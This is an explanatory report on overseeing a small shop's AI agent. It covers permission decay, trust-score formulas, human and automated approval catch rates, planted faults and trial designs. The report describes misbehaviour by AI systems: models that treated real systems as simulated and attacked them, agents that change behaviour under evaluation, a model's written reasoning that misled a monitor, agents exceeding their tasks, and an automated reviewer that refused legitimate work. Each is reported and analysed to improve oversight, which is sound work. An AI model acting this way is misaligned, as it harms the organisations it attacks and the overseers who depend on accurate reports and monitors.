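Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of four incidents shows how badly the second possibility can turn out. In cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of real organisations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. Anthropic first concluded that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. After investigating more closely, it concluded that the models had tended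 to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Claude Mythos 5 was the most worrying case. It repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated despite clear signs that they were real. When the researchers reran parts of the incident with stronger signs, the model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

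Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed how serious the problem was. None had combined conflicting signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution. The company then built simulated versions of the situation and ran one of them 150 times with each model. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of its runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of theirs.

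These rates are hard to extrapolate to real work. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that at least part of the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that agents may change their behaviour when they are being evaluated. Such a change may be getting harder to notice. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests of models indicate a weakening in several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system. These warnings are general and don't measure how agents treat suppliers, but they make it harder to justify 90% confidence that an agent will do no worse with real suppliers than with invented ones.

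A model has less reason to suspect a test when someone asks the shop about a late delivery than when the task involves a cyberattack. The unsent drafts also answer real requests, so if the shop keeps the instructions and tools the same in both stages, the agent has little basis for guessing whether anyone will send what it writes. This is a good reason to include shadow mode, even though approved emails provide more evidence per week.

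The Anthropic incidents also suggest how to review the drafts. One of the company's monitors, an AI model that reads records of other models' actions, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions during its incident. Mythos 5's written reasoning had misled the monitor into treating everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Human reviewers may be misled just as easily, so they should compare each supplier email with the shop's orders before they read the agent's explanation of it.

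## Letting permissions and evidence expire

Suppose the agent gets its 150 clean reviews of supplier emails and starts sending them on its own. The shop's busy season ends, and the agent writes to no suppliers for two months. The owner might take the permission back for two reasons. Specialists in access control, which governs who can reach which computer systems, would point out that the shop probably doesn't need a permission it isn't using, and an intruder who took over the agent could use it. Designers of trust scores for agents would point out that the reviews are getting old, and the agent or the suppliers may have changed since.

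Both are arguments for permission decay, which means narrowing or removing a permission after a period without use or without fresh evidence, but they aren't evidence that the agent would write bad emails.

The two arguments can also lead to opposite decisions. The agent deleted twelve accounts in three months, and nobody reviewed the deletions. A rule that revokes unused permissions would let it go on deleting accounts, because it still uses that permission, while a rule that requires fresh reviews would stop it.

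### Removing permissions that nobody uses

AWS's *SEC03-BP04 Reduce permissions continuously* advises customers to keep removing unused permissions from people and programs, so that a thief can do less with a stolen password or key. An agent poses a similar risk because hidden instructions in a supplier's reply might get it to misuse any tool it has. Removing a tool that the shop never uses prevents the agent from misusing that tool, however good the agent's work is.

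Yelp, the review website, built an early system of this kind for its employees and described it in 2018. Yelp logs each use of a permission and scans the logs once a day. When someone hasn't used a permission for a set number of days, the system opens a ticket or passes the case to a program that removes the access.

AWS and Google Cloud leave the removal of unused permissions to the customer. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a service that compares permissions with activity logs and reports unused roles, access keys, passwords and individual permissions. The service checks again every 24 hours and closes a report once someone uses the permission. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a similar service that suggests smaller sets of permissions. Android Developers' *App hibernation* explains that Android goes further and automatically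 resets an unused app's access to sensitive features.

| System | Period without use | What happens then | How access returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 90 days | The customer gets a report and decides | The customer grants it again |
| Google Cloud | 90 days by default | An administrator gets a suggestion and decides | The administrator can undo the change for 90 days |
| Android | "A few months" | The phone removes the permissions | The user grants them again |
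| Yelp | Set by the company, for example 90 days | A ticket or automatic removal | On request, within a couple of hours |

Google is deliberately vague about how long an Android app can go unused before it loses its permissions. A spokesperson told The Register in 2021 that an exact figure would help developers game the system. An agent could game a 90-day rule by using a permission needlessly once every 89 days. This would not work if the 90 days ran from the permission's last review instead of its last use.

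A new permission has no history of use, so these systems have to wait for data or judge it some other way. Google Cloud waits until it has at least 90 days of data, or 30 or 60 if the customer chooses. Yelp compared employees with their colleagues. If 95% of a team had a permission, the employee probably needed it, but a permission that only 1% had deserved a closer look. Google Cloud also uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions someone will need later, partly from which permissions other customers tend to use together. The shop could use comparisons with similar users to estimate whether its agent needs a permission, but not whether the agent would use it well.

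### How much goes unused, and what breaks

Most permissions in large organizations seem to go unused. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with the security company Cyera, found that 96% of the 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers went unused over 90 days. The study defined use generously, since a worker who could read thousands of documents and opened one counted as using the permission to read.

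The figure is still uncertain because Oso gives 4% both as the share of permissions that workers used and as the share of workers who did anything at all in most applications. Oso also reports that active workers used only 17% of their permissions. If 4% of workers were active and all workers had the same number of permissions, the share used would be about 0.7%, not 4%. Both companies also sell access-control products, and the data come from organizations that had already bought such tools.

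In its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report*, Microsoft found that only 2% of permissions in its customers' cloud accounts were in use in 2023, and that half of all permissions were high-risk. It also found that 40% of the accounts belonging to software had been inactive for at least 90 days.

Oso mainly worries that companies will let agents inherit the permissions of the employees they work for. People don't use most of their access because they work slowly and keep to routines, while an agent might try anything it can reach. The study didn't measure what agents do with inherited permissions, so it hasn't shown that this happens. But the concern is still a good reason to give an agent its own short list of permissions instead of a copy of an employee's.

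There is much less data on what breaks after permissions are removed. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) asserts that companies can revoke unused access without anyone noticing, but gives no results from companies that tried. The closest thing to a measurement comes from Google's Chrome browser, which removes a website's permission to send notifications if it sends many and the user rarely responds. Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome* reports that tests showed far fewer notifications and "only a minimal change in total notification clicks", but gives no figure for that change. A missed notification also does much less harm than a refund that never goes out.

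Netflix accepts that some removals will cause problems. Its security team told the computing magazine ;login: (2018) that new applications get most harmless permissions by default and then lose the ones they don't use. The newsletter tl;dr sec adds that Netflix's tool restores the permissions if it detects a failure. That works well when a missing permission makes a program crash. But an agent that can no longer issue bank refunds may offer store credit instead, and the shop's software would record a completed task rather than a failure.

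### Scores that drift towards neutral

Trust scores decay for a different reason, and usually by a formula. In the shared-memory system that Jlassi and colleagues designed, an agent's score moves back towards the neutral starting value of 0.5 whenever it has no new results:

T = 0.5 + (T₀ − 0.5) × 2^(−t/h)

Here T₀ is the last score, t is the number of days since then, and h is the half-life. The score's distance from the neutral value, 0.5, halves every 30 days. An agent with a score of 0.9 starts 0.4 above neutral, so after 60 days it is 0.1 above, at 0.6.

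The same formula raises a bad score. An agent at 0.2 starts 0.3 below neutral, and after 60 days of inactivity it is only 0.075 below, at about 0.43. If a permission required a score of 0.4, an agent that had got 80% of its work wrong would qualify without having done anything right in the meantime.

Sato holds that decay should not "penalize absence". In his draft standard, inactivity can lower a score to the neutral 0.5 but no further, so an agent that returns after a long break looks like a new agent rather than a bad one. That seems right, because a gap in the record contains no faults. But his rules conflict for agents with poor records. One rule forbids raising any score without new evidence, while another moves scores below 0.5 up towards neutral. Software can't follow both for an inactive agent at 0.2. The rule against raising scores is safer, since a bad record should improve only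 through better work.

Sato gives each of his five scales its own half-life:

| Scale | What it measures | Half-life | Sato's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 60 days | It depends on the agent's design, which is stable |
| Judgment | Whether it asks for help at the right moments | 45 days | New kinds of situation may weaken it |
| Effectiveness | Whether it finishes its tasks | 30 days | It depends on current conditions |
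| Precision | Whether it avoids actions it has to reverse | 30 days | It depends on how hard recent tasks were |
| Adaptability | Whether it adjusts after a refusal | 45 days | It depends on the current rules |

The reasons are plausible, but no measurements support the exact periods, and operators can change them.

The decay also has limited effect. In Sato's example, an agent is idle for 45 days and its judgment score falls from 0.88 to 0.69, but it keeps all its authority because no score has crossed a threshold. The system must warn an operator who wants to give an agent more authority if decay has pulled any of its scores more than 0.2 below its peak. Any new result on a scale restarts that scale's clock. Because the draft scores the agent as a whole, a refund could restart the clock for an agent that hadn't written to a supplier in months, unless the operator followed Sato's advice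 to keep separate records.

### Counting old reviews for less

The shop can count each old review as a fraction of a review instead of moving the score. With a 30-day half-life, a review from 60 days ago counts as a quarter of a review. At that age, the 150 clean reviews of supplier emails count as 37.5, so the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2% to 3/37.5, or 8%.

The agent's permission shrinks as the evidence ages, instead of ending all at once on the ninetieth day. At $2 per review, 150 clean reviews justify letting the agent act alone when a failure costs up to $100, but 37.5 justify it only up to $25. The agent could then keep asking suppliers for delivery dates, but a person would approve anything that might place an order.

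Discounting the counts is also fairer to bad records than moving the score. Two successes and eight failures become half a success and two failures, which is still a 20% success rate, though a less certain one. If the shop adds a starting tally, the average drifts towards the tally's average as the real counts shrink, so anyone reading it also needs to see how much evidence is left.

Once a category has gone a week without a new result, Schachter's system multiplies its successes and failures by 0.95 every day, giving them a half-life of about two weeks. An agent can act alone only if its average success rate is at least 85% and its uncertainty score is at most 0.15. An agent with 150 successes and no failures would lose that permission after about eight weeks without a new result, because its uncertainty score would have risen above the limit.

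In this system too, a bad agent benefits somewhat from doing nothing. The lowest level, which stops an agent from even proposing actions, applies only while the uncertainty score is below 0.40. If an agent with 3 successes and 9 failures did nothing, its score would rise above 0.40 in less than four weeks. But it could then only draft work for a person to approve.

Schachter credits the discounting with catching a real decline. After a provider updated a model, one agent's emails to publishers got worse, and within two weeks the agent went from acting alone to needing approval. It is hard to tell how much of that loss of autonomy came from the discounting, which pauses while new results come in, and how much from users rejecting or rewriting the agent's drafts. He also discards routine patterns after 60 days. For example, the system treats an invoice as low-risk if the agent has handled several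 of the same kind with approval, unless 60 days have passed since the last one.

A shop that discounted its reviews continuously would face another problem. If it adds r reviews a day and the half-life is h days, the discounted total never grows much beyond

r × h / ln 2

or about 1.44 × r × h. With five reviews a week and a 30-day half-life, the total levels off at about 31 reviews. Even if someone read all 20 supplier emails every week, it would level off at about 124, and the agent could never reach the 150 it needs. To hold the record at 150 with five reviews a week, the half-life would have to be about 146 days. With two a week, it would have to be a year. A half-life that suits a company with thousands of reviewed actions a day can permanently lock out an agent in a small shop.

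Schachter removes this ceiling by pausing the discount while new results arrive. But old successes then keep their full weight as long as the agent is busy, so a gradual decline in its performance takes longer to show.

### Why age should matter at all

Pilots face a rule that resembles permission decay. Under section 61.57 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations, a pilot may carry passengers only if they have made three takeoffs and three landings in the preceding 90 days. Those takeoffs and landings must have been in the same category and class of aircraft, and in the same type if that type requires its own rating. To carry passengers at night, the pilot must have made three takeoffs and three landings at night, with each landing to a full stop.

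Three safe landings, like a surgeon's five supervised operations, prove little by themselves, since the upper bound on the accident rate is still 63%. The rule makes sense because the pilot has already passed much harder tests, and because people lose skills they don't practise.

A language model doesn't lose skill through lack of practice. If the model, its instructions, its tools and the suppliers all stay the same, a review from last year is as informative as one from yesterday. A review's age matters only because something may have changed without anyone recording it. For example, a provider may have altered the model without renaming it, or a supplier may have started treating every message as an order.

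Other parts of the pilots' rule apply better to agents. Recent landings in one class of aircraft don't count for another, and recent refunds likewise shouldn't count as recent evidence of how an agent deals with suppliers. A pilot who hasn't flown for a while loses only the right to carry passengers, and can regain it by flying without them. Similarly, the shop could have a reviewer approve the agent's first few emails after a long gap. If those are sound and nothing else has changed, the shop has little reason to require another 150.

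### When something changes

Since change is the real concern, the shop should react to changes it knows about directly and use the calendar only for those it might miss. Each kind of change affects a different part of the record:

| Change | Evidence it weakens |
|---|---|
| New model | Every category |
| New instructions on refunds | Refunds, and replies that promise them |
| New refund tool | Refunds |
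| New order form at a supplier | Emails to that supplier |
| New tool for signing contracts | Any category in which the agent could now use it |

The change in the last row is easy to overlook because the agent's supplier emails may be as good as ever, even though a mistake in one could now lead to a signed contract. The old reviews still show how often the agent is wrong, but it was given permission when a mistake could lose at most $100.

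Throwing out all the evidence after every change would require a lot of human review. Suppose the provider releases a new model every three months and the shop adopts each one. If the record started again each time, the agent would need seven and a half weeks of approvals out of every 13, so a person would read every email more than half the time. If the shop counted each old review as half a review, the agent would start with the equivalent of 75 reviews and need less than four weeks of approvals.

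The size of that fraction should depend on how confident the owner is that the change made nothing worse. The shop can test this by keeping the requests behind its reviewed emails, having the new model answer them, and comparing the results before the model writes to anyone. A newer model may be better at most things but worse at one, as Schachter's agent was at writing to publishers, so the comparison should cover each category in which the agent acts alone.

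Systems can also attach a record to the wrong thing. Sato ties the record to the agent's network identity, so a new identity starts a new record. If an operator put a different model behind an old identity without resetting it, the new model would inherit scores it hadn't earned. An agent with a score of 0.2 could also return to 0.5 by registering again, just as cheaters in online markets escape their reputations by changing names. Recording the model, instructions and tools behind each result guards against both problems.

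### Emergency permissions

Some permissions are valuable even though they are rarely needed. For example, the shop's agent can suspend a customer's account when a stranger has taken it over. If takeovers happen at random times, about twice a year, then about 61% of them will come more than 90 days after the previous one. A rule that removes permissions after 90 days without use would therefore have removed this one before most of the emergencies.

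Scheduled work causes a similar problem. A job that runs on the first day of every quarter has 90 to 92 days between runs, so a 90-day rule can remove its permission just before it starts. Yelp's engineers noticed both cases and suggest either making an exception or removing the permission anyway and relying on being able to restore it quickly.

A wait of a couple of hours is acceptable for a quarterly report, but not when a thief is spending a customer's store credit. Android allows exceptions for apps that have to work in the background, such as one that reports a family member's location. Visontay and Jiang (2021) explain in *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* that developers can ask the user to turn off the automatic permission reset for such apps. For some groups of users, Google Cloud lets a company replace permanent access with the right to request temporary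 access, as described in *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations*. This helps an agent only if a person or an automatic rule can grant the request in time.

An exception to the 90-day rule makes sense when waiting in an emergency would cost more than leaving the permission where an intruder could use it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone hijacks the agent. If a hijacker could do $2,000 of damage by suspending accounts, keeping that permission costs an average of $20 a year. If a delay in suspending a stolen account costs $1,000, removing the permission under the rule costs about $1,220 a year, so the shop should keep it. Removing an unused tool for ordering stock might be the better choice. If a hijacker could order $5,000 of coats with it, keeping it costs an average of $50 a year. If the shop needs the tool once a year and can wait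 an afternoon, removing it costs perhaps $2 a year.

Keeping the permission doesn't show that it still works or that the agent will use it well. With two suspensions a year, the shop would need 75 years to collect 150 reviews. Instead, it can hold drills in which a made-up customer reports a stolen account and the agent has to suspend a test account. A monthly drill would reveal a broken tool within weeks, and it would count as use under a rule like Yelp's. Some drills should be false alarms, such as a stranger asking the shop to suspend someone else's account. Otherwise, an agent that suspends every account anyone mentions would pass every drill.

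## Checking that the policy reduces harm at a bearable cost in review

Caution in unchecked categories creates work for reviewers. If the shop has a person approve every supplier email, every refund above $20 and every account deletion, that person gets about 27 requests a week, which most people could read carefully. But if the shop split its actions into many more categories, or used an agent that took hundreds of actions an hour, the reviewer might start approving requests without reading them, and the log would show a long series of reviews with no faults found.

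### How people answer approval requests

Most of the data come from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission to run commands and change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later gave the figure as 97%. Neither post describes the sample, so the difference may not reflect a change in behavior. Both figures are for requests to take a single action. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time.

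An approval rate doesn't show how many bad requests users missed. If 3% of the requests were bad and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 97% and miss none. To tell careful users from careless ones, someone has to know which requests were bad.

Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also used the result to support a change it was making to its product.

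Other experiments found higher catch rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those overreaching actions.

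The wording of the request also matters. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants blocked 45% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt and 76% when the prompt focused on the consequences. With the second prompt, they also approved fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. Most of the improvement came from the added information, since participants blocked 68% of unsafe requests when they saw the same facts in a plain log. The shop might therefore improve its review process by showing reviewers a supplier's open orders beside each email.

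For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after noticing that the agent kept requesting similar permissions. These are self-reports, so people may have overstated how careful they were. Salerno and colleagues warn that a system shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline.

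### Watching instead of approving

Many programmers stop approving actions one at a time as they gain experience. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

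Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users monitor the work and step in when something goes wrong. But Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have changed a setting they never liked. Experienced users may also have attempted harder tasks, which need more human input.

Interruptions are hard to use in a record of oversight. Only 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. When nobody interrupts, we can't tell from the log whether anyone was watching, so an hour of uninterrupted work might contain 200 checked actions or none.

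### Reviewer overload and the clean record

If the shop's reviewers caught only 13.6% of faults, as Anthropic's testers did, the 150 clean refund reviews would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 15% instead of 2%. If they caught 5%, the bound would be about 40%.

The rule n = 3L/R would not reveal this, because the catch rate cancels out. The shop would still stop reviewing $100 refunds after 150 clean reviews. Stopping would be correct in a narrow sense, since reviewers who miss so much aren't worth $2 per refund. But the agent could be losing the shop $15 per refund, so the shop needs better reviews before it gives the agent more freedom.

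Asking a reviewer to check fewer actions might reduce harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 50 requests, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When software sent the reviewer all 125 actions in a set, 39% of the dangerous ones got through. That share was lowest, at 22%, when the software sent 72% of the actions. The result follows from the assumption about fatigue, and no human reviewers took part, so the percentages are only illustrative.

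People may also review each request more carefully if the agent asks mainly about unfamiliar actions. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 64% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully. But one of Yan's other groups gives a reason for doubt. Its participants set rules in advance for whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask or could never act on each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18.

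This group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. When the agent asked about such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan later added participants to this group without assigning them at random. Still, the shop can't assume that fewer requests will make its reviewers stricter.

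### Automated reviewers

Several coding tools now use a second AI model to approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic made its version, auto mode, the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without review. For most other actions, such as shell commands, a fast check flags signs of danger, and the model then reasons carefully about the flagged actions. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't persuade it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

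*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar feature in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and the reviewer judges only actions that would leave it. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

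The coding tool Cursor has a reviewer too. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They don't report how many bad actions it approves.

Independent tests have been much less favorable than the companies' own. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far it could go. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Some of these were file edits that its reviewer never checked, but the reviewer also approved 70% of the overreaching actions it did check.

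In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to test the reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that it could delete only the user's own. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 actions that exceeded what was authorized, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the results the agent had seen.

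The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with and without a sentence stating the limits:

| Reviewer | Test | Bad actions approved | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Company test: 52 real overreaching actions, 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | Company test: the dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% | Not given |
| Codex | Company test: invented overreaching actions, real ones that users had approved | 10% | 0.9% |
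| All three products | Independent replay, limits not stated | 67–92% | 10–42% |
| All three products | Independent replay, limits stated | 8–26% | 2–3% |

The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's to the different tasks. The replay supports this explanation, because the same reviewers did far better once they knew the rules. When Yang and colleagues had the agents repeat all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three agents proposed an action that broke those limits. So writing "never agree to a quantity" into the shop agent's instructions may prevent more faults than adding a reviewer.

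The developer and blogger Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it also warned that the feature shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### Whether an automated approval counts as a review

The formula p ≈ 3/(n × c) works for any reviewer whose catch rate is known, including a program. With a catch rate of 89%, 150 automated approvals would put the upper bound at about 2.2%. That is much stronger evidence than 150 approvals from people with a catch rate of 13.6%.

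But the 89% applies to dangerous shell commands. A reviewer that looks for destructive or unauthorized actions may not notice an email that quotes the wrong price. If its catch rate for wrong prices is close to zero, even 10,000 approvals provide almost no evidence that the agent quotes prices correctly.

Automated reviewers can also make the same mistake every time. A reviewer that doesn't know users may delete only their own files may approve every violation of that rule, so 1,000 approvals could repeat a single error. Some verdicts change when the same case is reviewed again. Gomes and McPeak ran one case repeatedly and took a split such as six approvals and four blocks as a sign that the reviewer's instructions were unclear.

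It also matters whether the reviewer is independent of the agent. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Qwen Code used the same model to act and to review, so the reviewer might miss the same problems as the agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents, chosen for their detail. Of these, 37 clearly described activity records, but only four were clear about whether the checker was independent.

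The shop should therefore log automated approvals in a separate column and count them as reviews only for the kinds of fault that the automated reviewer has been shown to catch in that category. If supplier emails have only automated approvals, they remain unchecked until someone has measured which faults the reviewer catches in them. The same caution applies to human approvals, though a person who knows the suppliers is more likely to notice a fault that nobody thought to list.

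### Planting known faults

To estimate a catch rate near 80% to within 10 percentage points, the shop would need to plant about 60 faulty emails in the review queue, such as one that orders 100 coats instead of 10. At three a week, that would take 20 weeks. If the shop also has an automated reviewer, it can test that reviewer on the same emails.

The software must stop a planted email even if the reviewer approves it. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the prompt never ran the dangerous command. The shop should also keep planted faults out of the agent's record and put some late in long review sessions, when reviewers are likely to miss more.

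The measured catch rate may still be higher than the rate for real faults. If 1% of real emails are faulty and the shop makes one email in ten a planted fault, reviewers will see faults far more often than usual and may stay more alert. Planted faults also test only whether reviewers catch problems that someone has thought of.

### Delay and refused work

A policy that blocked every action would prevent every fault, so the shop also has to measure how much good work the policy blocks. Yang and colleagues replayed Claude Code's requests with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the reviewer. The number of bad actions approved fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but the number of authorized actions blocked rose from 23 to 134 out of 224. The new model had responded with a refusal to all 197 requests that reached the second check, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block.

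Trębacz and colleagues track how often Codex sends a request to leave the sandbox, how much delay the reviews add and how often users overrule the reviewer. The shop could record the wait for each request and have a second person check some of the refusals.

Suppose reviewers check 260 supplier emails in three months. Each email costs $2 to review and $2 in delay, for a total of $1,040. If the reviewers stop three faults that would have cost $100 each, they save $300. At those rates, reviewing every email indefinitely would cost more than it saves. Reviewing only the first 150 is a one-time cost of $600, and the record may then allow the agent to act alone.

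Workarounds are another sign that a policy is too burdensome. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the system had approved the actions automatically, in some cases because the user had turned off all prompts. In 31, the prompts gave too little information to be useful. Because the study covers only reports of mishandled files, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

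### Comparing checked and unchecked categories

To find out whether the lack of a review record predicts faults, a company could compare random samples of actions from checked and unchecked categories. The samples should contain actions that would do similar harm if they went wrong, such as $50 refunds and $50 store credits. Otherwise, the unchecked sample might be mostly deletions and the checked sample mostly draft replies. Only the first reviews in an unchecked category count, because after those the category has a record.

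Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of actions in which reviewers find a fault. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

reviews. If reviewers miss some faults, both shares shrink and n grows:

| True fault rate, checked | True fault rate, unchecked | Catch rate | Reviews in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
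| 1% | 3% | 100% | 765 |
| 1% | 3% | 80% | 960 |
| 1% | 3% | 13.6% | 5,750 |
| 1% | 5% | 80% | 355 |

The shop's agent takes about 21 unchecked actions a week, almost all of them supplier emails, so 960 reviews would take 46 weeks. By then, supplier emails would have one of the longest records in the shop.

The comparison also needs many categories, because actions in the same category tend to succeed or fail together. With 24 reviews per category and a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 2.15, and each group needs about 2,060 reviews from 86 categories. Only a large company, or a vendor that combines data from many customers, could run this study.

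Even a clear difference in faults between checked and unchecked categories would need careful interpretation. Checked categories might have fewer faults because reviewers' corrections led someone to improve the agent's instructions, or more if people chose to review the work they trusted least.

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a lack of past oversight predicts harm after accounting for how much damage a failure could do. Anthropic compared harm under manual approval and auto mode in Claude Code, but didn't separate actions with a review history from those without one. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks.

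A randomized trial could test the policy itself. A company with hundreds of new categories of action where mistakes do little harm could require approval in half of them, chosen at random, and let the agent act alone in the rest while reviewers check a sample afterwards. The company could then compare the total losses in each half from faults, reviewers' time, delays and good work refused. Unchecked categories might have more faults and still not justify approval in advance, if the faults were easy to fix or reviewers missed most of them.
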